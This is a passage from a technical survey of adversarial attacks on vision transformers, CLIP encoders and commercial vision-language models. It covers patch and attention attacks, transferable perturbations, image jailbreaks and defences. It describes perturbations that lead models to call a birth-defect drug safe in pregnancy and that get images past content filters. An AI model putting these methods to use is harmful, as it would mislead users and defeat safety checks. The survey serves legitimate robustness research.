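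Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparser weights, meaning that more of them are close to zero. Their theoretical bound on errors under attack is tighter for sparser networks. But when they pushed a ResNet towards sparser weights, its worst-case accuracy rose by only about 2 points, while the gap to some transformers was 10 to 20 points. Sparsity therefore explains at most a small part of the advantage. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that comparisons of the two designs have mostly measured performance and have not analysed the role of attention in adversarial training.

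Patch size had a clearer effect. When Liu and colleagues shrank a ViT's patches from 8 pixels to 2, its accuracy under $L_\infty$ AutoAttack rose from 35.0% to 38.0%, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 30.7% to 23.8%. PVTv2 showed the same trade-off. Smaller patches made these transformers behave more like CNNs, more resistant to the attack they had trained against and less resistant to others.

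Many developers now start from a network pretrained on a large dataset, and this changes the ranking again. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks, with up to 90 million parameters, after adversarial fine-tuning on six small datasets. The tests covered clean images, attacks under all three norms and common corruptions. A CNN came first on every dataset. ConvNeXt-Base did best overall, averaging 66% across all the tests, followed by two networks that combine convolution with attention.

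That result counts against any general advantage for transformers, including under norms the networks had not trained against. It does not clearly favor traditional CNNs either, because ConvNeXt borrows patches, larger filters and GELU from transformers. Fine-tuning mattered more than the choice among the top designs. The best score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than the best after 5, while ConvNeXt's total was only about 6% above the runner-up's. The study did not test networks as large as the largest image encoders.

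### The claim that survives

ViTs with 16-pixel patches tend to resist extremely small pixel changes better than ResNets when neither is adversarially trained, but both fail at standard perturbation budgets. Among adversarially trained models, neither design has a consistent advantage. Under distribution shift, a well-trained transformer does better than an ordinary ResNet of similar size, but a CNN with the right architectural components can match it without self-attention.

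## Attacks on patches and attention

ViTs resist very faint changes spread over a whole photo slightly better than ResNets do, but an attacker can also concentrate the change in one place. Repainting one 16-by-16-pixel square alters only 0.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel photo. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, that square can correspond to exactly one token, so the attacker controls that token completely and leaves the other 195 patches unchanged. Self-attention can spread the effect to every other token in the first layer, which a CNN's small filters cannot do.

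How much gets through depends on the attention weights. Suppose all 197 keys have the same score for some query, so that each gets 0.5% of the attention. If the attacker raises the score of one key by 8, its share becomes

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+196}\approx 0.94 .$$

That head's output for the query is then almost entirely the value vector of the attacker's patch.

### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

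*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares natural corruption of individual image patches with adversarial perturbation of them. DeiT transformers withstood natural corruption better than ResNets but were more vulnerable to adversarial patches. Perturbing a single patch fooled one DeiT on 61.5% of images. Attention helps explain both results, because the transformers largely ignored naturally corrupted patches but shifted their attention to adversarial ones.

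Gu and colleagues also proposed smoothing the attention as a remedy, by raising the temperature of its softmax. In the example above, dividing all the scores by 2 would cut the attacker's share from 94% to 22%. *PatchGuard* (2025) offers some indirect support. It sorts brain scans into five groups by how widely a ViT's last layer spreads its attention, and reports that the groups with wider attention lost less accuracy in locating abnormalities under PGD. However, the groups contain different scans, so something else about the images could explain the difference.

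### Patch-Fool

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack on transformers that targets a patch already receiving a lot of attention. The attack aims both to make the classifier err and to draw more attention to that patch. They tested it on 2,500 ImageNet photos. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack when the attack aimed only to make the classifier err and chose patches by the most damaging method.

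| Network | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| DeiT-B | 22.1 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.6 | 7.4 |

The smaller transformer did much worse than the CNN of similar size, but the larger transformer and CNN scored nearly the same with one patch. Adding the attention objective lowered DeiT-B's score to 19.0%. With patches chosen at random, DeiT-S still scored only 7.4%, so the attacker hardly needs to know where to put the patch. ResNet-50 scored 31.6% in the same test.

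Fu and colleagues then varied how many pixels the attacker could change and by how much, which reversed the ranking:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the photo's pixels, all in one patch | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.5% of the pixels, all in one patch | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| One patch, by up to 8/255 per value | 66.8 | 51.2 |
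| One patch, by up to 128/255 per value | 14.5 | 24.6 |

The second and third rows allow the same number of changed pixels, about 250. These pixels do more damage to the transformer when packed into one patch and more damage to the CNN when scattered over the photo. This fits the design of the two networks, since 250 scattered pixels change many tokens slightly, while 250 in one patch replace nearly all of one token. So neither a faint-noise test nor a patch test can show which network is more robust in general.

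### How a saturated softmax misleads an attack

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, and the gradient through self-attention has two parts. Write $A(X)$ for the attention weights that a head computes from its input tokens $X$. Leaving out the value matrix, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\big(A(X)\,X\big)=\big(\nabla A(X)\big)\,X+A(X)\,\nabla X .$$

The term with $\nabla A(X)$ describes how a change to the input redirects attention. The other term describes how the same change alters the content that the tokens pass on while attention stays fixed. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) measured both terms on a single photo in pretrained ViTs and DeiTs, and found that the first was typically about 20 times smaller.

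The softmax causes this because it saturates when an attention weight is near 0 or 1, so small changes in the score have almost no effect. If a key has attention weight $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the key's own score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.005 when $p$ is 0.5%, and 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. PGD therefore gets only a small gradient for raising the score of a patch that starts with 0.5% of the attention, even though raising the score by 8 would give the patch 94%. PGD mostly changes what the patch passes on and does little to increase the attention it gets. As with other forms of gradient masking, the network then looks more robust than it is.

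Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds an objective defined on the attention scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not vanish. It optimizes the patch so that its key matches as many queries as possible, or the class token's query in particular. One key can match many queries because, in trained transformers, queries tend to form one cluster and keys another. Moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them. Training also makes the query and key matrices amplify small differences. The largest amplification factor in the first layer of DeiT-B was 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

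The attack used a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Momentum" means that PGD averages its gradients over several steps. In the last column, the attack also uses the objective for the class token.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
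| ViT-B, 384-pixel photos | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel photos | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Under plain PGD, DeiT-B with 384-pixel images seems more robust than ResNet-50, but the stronger attacks reverse the order. Evaluating a transformer with an attack that works well on CNNs can therefore overstate its robustness. But momentum accounts for much of the improvement, and for nearly all of it in the last row, so the neglected attention weights are only part of the problem.

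Croce and Hein (2022) later reported a similar result in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*. They attacked DeiT-B with a patch in the same corner and reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. Their attack used Auto-PGD, from AutoAttack, to reduce the correct class's lead over the other classes, with no attention objective. A good enough search can evidently get past the saturated softmax without targeting attention directly.

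The corner position also favours the CNN, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge, because a patch in the centre could affect it more. When Croce and Hein let the attack try every position, ResNet-50 classified just 1.2% of photos correctly and DeiT-S 0%. XCiT-S, a transformer with a different form of attention and some convolutions, did best with 4.1%. Much of the large gap that Fu and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was therefore due to the strength of the attack. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S resists pasted textures no better than a ResNet-50 trained with similar augmentation, which also suggests that the two designs are closer in robustness than the early patch studies implied.

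Object detection provides clearer evidence that attention spreads a patch's effect across the image. The detector DETR passes a CNN's output through a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near a corner of the image, covering less than 0.64% of it, and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. They excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch from the score. On 100 images, an ordinary attack reduced the ResNet-101 version's mean average precision from 54.4 to 31.8. An attack that targeted only the attention in the transformer's first layer, not the detector's output, reduced it to 2.1. The attention attack was much less effective against the ResNet-50 version, which still scored 29.5.

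### Patches that straddle the grid

Gu and colleagues found that a patch fooled DeiT more often when it lined up with the grid and filled one token. Moving it off the grid lowered the fooling rate from 61.5% to 47.9%. Croce and Hein compared aligned patches with patches centred on a point where four tokens meet, which cover a quarter of each token. Against XCiT-S, the centred patches worked better, leaving 4.9% of photos correctly classified compared with 6.7% for aligned patches. Against DeiT-S, both kinds left 0%, although the aligned patches raised the loss much more.

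The advantage of straddling on XCiT-S is 18 photos in 1,000, which is weak evidence that it is the better strategy in general. The result does show that testing only aligned patches can miss some vulnerabilities. It also matters for printed patches, because someone who sticks a patch on an object can't control how it will line up with the token grid in the camera's image, and a strong attack doesn't seem to depend on that alignment.

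### From image files to printed patches

A printed patch must also remain effective after printing and camera capture, despite sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting (*AdvScene*, 2026). Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool avoid these obstacles because they change digital images directly.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to tell pictures of people from other pictures, then optimised patches under simulated random rotation, resizing, lighting changes and creases like those in clothing. They define the attack success rate as the share of pictures of people that the model labels "non-person" with the patch in place. The rate ranged from 40.0% for a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, to 99.97% for one pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It was 66.4% for a model pretrained on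 ordinary ImageNet and 65.2% for one using DINOv3.

These rates are weak evidence about attacks on single tokens, because the patches covered about 30% to 60% of the image. The dataset consists of crops around each object, so a patch of that size can hide much of the person. Cools and colleagues left comparisons with plain or random patches to future work. Their success rate also counts people the model would have missed anyway. In one of their two baseline tests, the DINOv3 model missed 31% of people without any patch. The creases are realistic, but they did not print the patches.

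Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed adversarial decals for vehicle roofs seen from above. They limited the optimisation to colours that their printer could produce, and tested the decals on CNNs and transformers. They compared every decal with a control of the same size, and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The decals raised no detector's miss rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the control.

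Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from the printed decals. Their test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate they had measured in simulation, since the true rate could be as high as 13.3%. Two earlier studies they cite also found that printed patches seen from overhead were much less effective than digital ones.

Results differ at closer range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches 24 cm wide hid people from detectors, most effectively at 1 to 1.5 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports high success rates after printing. Distance is a likely reason for the contrast, because a camera loses fine detail as it moves away. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues assumed, a decal 2 metres wide is only about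 36 pixels across. These studies show that printed patches can work in some conditions, but they do not establish that an attack on one token's attention would still work after printing.

### Massive activations

Attention can also concentrate on a token without an attack. Many transformers develop massive activations, a few internal values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A token with such a value often receives a large share of the attention.

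Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these values help to make a network robust. Their argument starts from a neuron that switches on when $w^\top x+b$ rises above zero. The distance from its input $x$ to the switching point is

$$\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|} .$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and gives a weight of 0.5 to an entry of $x$ that equals 200. If the other entries and $b$ contribute little, the input is about 100 units from the switching point, so a small perturbation can't flip the neuron. When most neurons are this far from switching, the network behaves almost linearly around the image, which leaves fewer abrupt changes for an attack to exploit.

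Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations and robustness under AutoAttack emerged together during training in several kinds of small networks, including ViTs and a ResNet. When they set the four largest activations in a small ViT to zero, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%.

That is evidence that the ViT's stability depends on these values, but zeroing them also cut its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the effect may be general damage. Replacing them with their average value would be a cleaner test, since earlier work on language models found that doing this to massive activations does almost no harm. The ViT training experiments also used tiny perturbations of 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The theorem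 behind the argument leaves out attention and normalisation. A ViT normalises each token before every MLP, so the huge value does not reach the neurons at full size.

In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) suspect that attackers exploit massive activations. This is compatible with the view that networks rely on these activations, since disturbing them could then be an effective attack. They added ten learned tokens to DINOv2, which they believe return the activations to their usual levels. With the base-sized model, accuracy under a PGD attack of 8/255 rose from 0% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. They call this a white-box attack, but they computed it on the original model, without the added tokens. The result therefore measures robustness to attacks transferred from the original model, and an attacker who knew the tokens might do much better.

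In vision-language models, massive activations can appear or disappear with little effect on the answer. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, examined 25 such models and found that ten form massive activations on image tokens inside the language model. In nine of the ten, changing pixels by at most 1/255 was enough to create or remove one. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, but the attack did not try to change them, so this does not measure how robust the answers are. Because such small changes can create or remove a massive activation, its presence is a poor sign that a model will withstand an attack.

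## Attacks on the shared image-text embedding and on the models built on it

An ordinary attack such as PGD pushes a classifier away from the correct label, so it needs a list of classes. An image encoder such as CLIP's outputs only an embedding, but an attacker can alter an image to change its embedding directly. Zero-shot classifiers, image search and many vision-language models work from such embeddings, so one altered image can cause errors in all of them, including in tasks the attacker never considered.

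### Moving an embedding

Let $f$ be an image encoder, $x$ an image and $\delta$ the perturbation. The untargeted attack makes the embedding of the altered image as dissimilar as possible from that of the original:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The attacker runs PGD as before, but follows the gradient of this similarity instead of a classification loss. The search has to start at a random point within the budget because the gradient is zero at the original image, where the similarity is at its maximum of 1.

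In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an embedding $e$ and moves the image towards it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,e\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The target $e$ can be the embedding of another image or of a text. The attack can succeed even if the image's embedding doesn't reach $e$. In the invented example, shifts of 0.03 in similarity were enough to change the dog photo's label.

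Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial model, so they optimise the perturbation on public encoders, called surrogates, and rely on it transferring to the target. Most attacks average the similarity over several surrogates so that the perturbation does not depend on features specific to one of them.

A single surrogate can sometimes be enough. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used one public CLIP model and compared directions instead of positions. With $g$ for the text encoder, $t$ for the name of the target and $y$ for the name of what the image really shows, their method raises

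$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x),\ g(t)-g(y)\big).$$

Taking differences removes much of what a dataset's images share, such as their style, so the perturbation depends less on those shared features. The resulting pattern made ImageNet classifiers output the chosen class on 85% of images in the best case. Many of the 85 models Xu and colleagues tested were ordinary classifiers, so a perturbation made on CLIP can also work on models that do not contain CLIP.

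### Written words and altered captions

A typographic attack places a written word in the scene, and the model responds to the word instead of the object. In 2021, OpenAI researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP's training encourages this, because web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. An attacker can write the label by hand, without access to the model's gradients or weights and without a surrogate model. The change is plainly visible and confined to one region, so a limit on the change per pixel does not describe it.

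Optimised perturbations can resemble typographic attacks even when no one intends it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) started from random pixels and moved the image's embedding towards that of a sentence saying that a named public figure was smoking. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and legible fragments of the sentence, because drawing letters was one way to raise the similarity between the two embeddings.

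An attacker can also change only the text. In image-text retrieval, a model ranks captions by their similarity to an image, or images by their similarity to a caption. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) compares three attacks made on ALBEF, an older image-text model. The success rates below show how often, in percent, each attack kept the right caption from ranking first.

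| Attack | What it changes | On ALBEF | Transferred to CLIP with a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Image | 94.8 | 21.9 |
| BERT-Attack | Caption | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 95.3 | 55.6 |

Changing the caption was the weaker attack on ALBEF but the stronger one on CLIP. This may be partly because BERT-Attack replaces words, which can change the caption's meaning. When it does, a lower rank is not clearly an error.

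Attacks on CLIP's text encoder matter for search and zero-shot classification but not for models like LLaVA, which do not use it.

### One pattern for every image

Most of these attacks make a new perturbation for each image, but X-Transfer adds the same faint pattern to every image. Huang and colleagues tested it on nine CLIP-type encoders excluded from the search, with a perturbation budget of 12/255.

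They define success as the relative loss of accuracy. If an encoder labels 70% of clean images correctly and 28% of altered ones, the success rate is $(70-28)/70$, or 60%. This measure cannot always reach 100%. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, guessing still gives 10% accuracy, so the maximum success rate against an encoder with 90% clean accuracy is about 89%.

With 64 surrogates, the mean success rate over eight datasets and nine encoders was 75.6%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. The 64-surrogate rate was 87.6% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, close to that ceiling, and 63.4% on ImageNet.

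Most of the improvement comes from using more surrogates. With one surrogate, X-Transfer reached 48.4%, slightly below the rate for the best earlier pattern, which was also computed on a single CLIP encoder. The rate rose to 69.2% with 16 surrogates and 73.6% with 32.

Using all the surrogates at every step would be slow, so the search picks a few of them each time. It gives surrogate $i$ the score

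$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how similar the altered and original embeddings still are on that encoder, $n_i$ is how often the search has picked it, and $n$ is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours those that the search has neglected. Picking one of 16 encoders at each step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8. The scoring rule itself matters less, since picking at random still gave 66.9%.

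The search picked ViTs most often. Patterns made on ViTs also worked on ResNet encoders, but patterns made on ResNets transferred poorly to ViTs. An attacker targeting both types of encoder therefore does better to make the patterns on ViTs.

Many of the patterns look to people like buildings mixed with meaningless letters, but CLIP encoders associate them with quite different things, including cheese. The patterns also depend on the encoders' training data. For example, encoders trained on satellite images produce patterns that look like satellite images.

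### Uneven damage in vision-language models

Huang and colleagues also applied the pattern to four open vision-language models. The table shows what percentage of its original score each model lost with the 64-surrogate pattern. The first two tests are captioning and the last two are question answering.

| Model | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
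| LLaVA-7B | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The average rate is 38%, about half that for zero-shot classification. On VizWiz questions, the pattern lowered MiniGPT-4's score by less than the 8.7% drop caused by a pattern designed for ordinary classifiers. Using more surrogates did not always strengthen the attack, since the 32-surrogate pattern lowered VizWiz scores more than the 64-surrogate one for all four models.

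MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same image encoder, yet BLIP-2's performance on MSCOCO fell more than twice as much, so the encoder alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is. The two models connect the encoder to different language models and process images at different resolutions. Huang and colleagues had to enlarge their 224-pixel pattern to 448 pixels for MiniGPT-4 and 364 for BLIP-2, which may have weakened it more for MiniGPT-4.

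Huang and colleagues tested the targeted version of the pattern by adding the attacker's chosen text to the list of classes, and the encoders picked it for 80.4% of images. The vision-language models' captions for MSCOCO photos matched the target text less closely. They scored between 11 and 18 on BLEU-4, which measures shared phrases and would give an exact copy 100. These scores suggest some overlap with the target, but they don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the responses "closely match" it.

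Another comparison suggests that newer open models are harder to attack, though this depends on the attack. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested two models as shopping agents in a simulated online store. Three gradient-based attacks succeeded 52.6% to 66.9% of the time against LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 6.5% to 15.5% of the time against the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Paredes La Torre suggests that the models' architectures explain the difference. But a stronger transfer attack from October 2026 succeeded on 82.1% of images against the same Qwen model. The tasks and definitions of success differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the low success rates of simple attacks are only weak evidence that Qwen is robust.

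### Misleading production systems

Zhang and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to commercial models using methods about ten years old and without access to the models' weights. They ran PGD on several public CLIP models for 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255, to maximise the summed similarity between the perturbed image and a chosen text or image. They also applied random changes to the image during the search so that the perturbation would survive small alterations.

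In the first experiment, they moved eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the text "fake news", then asked six models, five times per photo, whether the picture was authentic. In the second, they used photos of ten public figures and moved each towards each of the other nine, making 90 altered photos. They asked four models who was shown, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people. The table shows percentages.

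| Model | Historical photo called fake | Target person named | True person not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | – | – |

The identity results are the stronger evidence, because a model that was merely confused would almost never name the person the attacker had chosen. Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with that of a specific other person.

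The results for historical photos are harder to interpret because the altered photos had been manipulated. A model might call a photo fake because it detected the added noise, and the experiment would count this as a successful attack. This is plausible because in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT mistook an original portrait and its altered copy for two different people, but all correctly identified the manipulated picture when asked. The results also don't include how often the models called the unaltered photos fake. Moving the same eight photos towards an unrelated text would show how much of the effect comes from the words "fake news".

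Zhang and colleagues also perturbed a photo of an inexpensive watch so that its embedding moved towards that of a Rolex. Every model tested then recommended the watch over a much more expensive competitor. In another test, they perturbed a photo of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that its embedding resembled that of a prenatal supplement. ChatGPT called the drug safe in pregnancy. Five of the six models tested separately did the same in all five attempts each, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The same technique also got images past content filters that had rejected the originals.

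A reverse image search may not correct the error. For one altered portrait, Google's search returned results about the wrong person, which an agent could mistake for confirmation.

### Chosen images, printed words and visible noise

Zhang and colleagues picked the source and target images for their demonstrations by hand, and say that some combinations work much better than others. Their success rates are therefore poor estimates for an arbitrary pair of images. But an attacker can also choose images, and can test them privately before publishing one, so Zhang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve. The 90 identity pairings are less selective than the demonstrations because they include every combination of the ten people.

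Text in the image makes attacks harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photo in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. When they altered the whole screenshot, it worked on some models. With an article that named its subject in the headline, five of six models still gave the name of an unrelated public figure in every attempt. But when asked what the article said about the person, the model answered correctly from the text. Evidently the model could still read the printed name, and the question determined whether the name affected the answer.

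The drug packages also carried prominent text, and those attacks needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) excludes text-heavy screenshots and line drawings from its attack's intended scope. Results on ordinary photos are therefore a poor guide to attacks on documents.

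The usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is twice the ImageNet standard of 4/255, and the noise is sometimes visible. In the identity experiment, the success rate for naming the target fell to nearly zero at 4/255 and rose well above the reported rates at 16/255. The required budget depends on the task, though, because making a product look less attractive requires a less specific error than making one face resemble another. At 4/255, perturbing an image of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of candy was enough to turn most models' recommendations towards a competitor.

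A long answer can also expose the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes whose image had been perturbed towards a famous brand, it named the brand, which an attentive user could see was wrong.

### Tests of later models

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested newer commercial models with stronger attacks and randomly chosen target images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used 1,000 ordinary photos and 1,000 targets. They asked each model to describe both the altered photo and the target. Another model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The attack used only three CLIP encoders as surrogates and, at a budget of 16/255, succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models.

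Results on six models show how much the budget and the method matter, with the older M-Attack and the more recent MPCAttack as comparisons.

| Budget | M-Attack | MPCAttack | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 34.3 | 47.7 |
| 12/255 | 29.7 | 60.2 | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 81.4 |

At the budget Zhang and colleagues usually used, even the best attack failed on more than half of the random pairs. This supports the suspicion that hand-picked images improved their results, although they also ran their search for 15,000 steps instead of 300.

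In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogate models, including DINOv2 and a small vision-language model. Their attack matches the altered photo's overall embedding to the target's. It also groups the target's patch tokens into ten clusters and matches these to clusters in the altered photo. In August 2026 they tried the attack on five recent models, using the same 1,000 pairs as on earlier models. The budget was 16/255, and the similarity threshold was again 0.5.

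| Earlier model | Success | Later model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 |

The other two GPT-5.6 models had rates of 55.7% and 59.6%. The later OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to mislead than their predecessors, but the later Google model was slightly easier. Two older attacks produced the same pattern, so it probably reflects the models rather than the particular attack.

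Counting a similar description as a success is a looser criterion than requiring a wrong name or a wrong purchase. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the models describe metallic or scissor-like features in an altered photo of a bird, which only partly matches the intended target. But the weakest attack that Jia and colleagues tested succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs, so chance matches are rare and nearly all of the successes above are due to the perturbation.

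Nie and colleagues also tested models with questions about altered photos, a test that does not depend on similar captions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. When GPT-5.5 used high reasoning effort instead of none, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The rise is small, but there was no sign that more reasoning helped the model recover the original picture, and the extra reasoning steps still start from the same misleading image tokens.

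In a test on 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%, and the best of six defences, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. The 100 pairs were easier to attack than the full set of 1,000, on which the undefended rate was 75.0%, so these figures are a better measure of each defence's effect than of the remaining risk. The attack was not adapted to any of the defences, and an adapted one might succeed more often.

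### Why misrecognition transfers better than image jailbreaks

Some attackers optimise images to jailbreak a model, which means making it comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attack succeeds if the language model produces the forbidden answer, whatever the model recognises in the image. Attacks that only cause misrecognition, by contrast, leave the model's alignment intact.

Two studies from 2024, led by Schaeffer and by Rando, found that image jailbreaks made on some vision-language models did not work on others. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal vectors usually cannot, because two models can represent the same information in different ways.

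They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector for the input $x$. The second uses the rotated vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and rotates its weights to match, so the rotation cancels out. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal vectors changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by

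$$w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network. The ratio of $\delta$'s effect on the second network to its effect on the first then has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt H$, which is about 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. The effect on the second network is as likely to be opposite to what the attacker intends as in line with it.

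Experiments agree with this in simple cases. Gupta and colleagues trained ten identical ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Pixel perturbations transferred between them, but perturbations of their internal layers mostly did not. Text jailbreaks transferred among 16 vision-language models sometimes worked on every request and sometimes on none. Image jailbreaks could transfer only between models whose image vectors were arranged very similarly when they reached the language model.

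To apply the theory to images, Gupta and colleagues treat text as the real input of a vision-language model and images as closer to a change in its internal vectors. The analogy is useful but doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer. An image jailbreak also consists of pixels, and in the two-network example, any change to the pixels would transfer perfectly. Misrecognition attacks do transfer, although they go through the same encoder and connection to the language model.

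A more likely explanation is that the models describe the contents of pictures similarly but share little other behavior. Developers train their encoders on similar images and captions, then train the rest of each model to answer questions about what is in the picture. If a perturbation makes several encoders represent a dog as a cat, each language model receives vectors it has learned to describe as a cat. An image jailbreak may produce vectors unlike those of any ordinary picture, and no such training makes different language models respond to them in the same way.

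Several findings fit this explanation. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open vision-language models, measuring whether two networks find the same images similar, regardless of rotations of the embedding space. The late layers matched well, sometimes better just before the final layer than at it, and spreading the attack over these layers improved transfer. The smoking figure in Zhang and colleagues' optimised image also suggests that such perturbations contain real features of the target. The X-Transfer patterns are a reason for caution, however, because people see buildings in them where the encoders represent something else.

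The evidence that image jailbreaks transfer badly is also weaker than it may seem, because it consists largely of failed attempts. Early attempts to cause misrecognition failed too. Against the six earlier commercial models that Jia and colleagues tested, two attacks published in 2025 succeeded on 0.1% and 0.6% of pairs, while their own attack succeeded on 75.0%. A better search could likewise make image jailbreaks transfer more often. None of the studies described here made a fair comparison of the two kinds of attack, using the same surrogates, budget and target models for both.

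## Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training is the most reliable known defence against adversarial perturbations. Developers use the network's current weights to compute perturbations that fool it, then train it on the perturbed images. This works for classifiers and for encoders such as CLIP. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images, multiplies the compute needed for training, and protects best against the kind of attack used in training.

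### One training step

Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the $N$ training images and their labels. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the loss $L$ under the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

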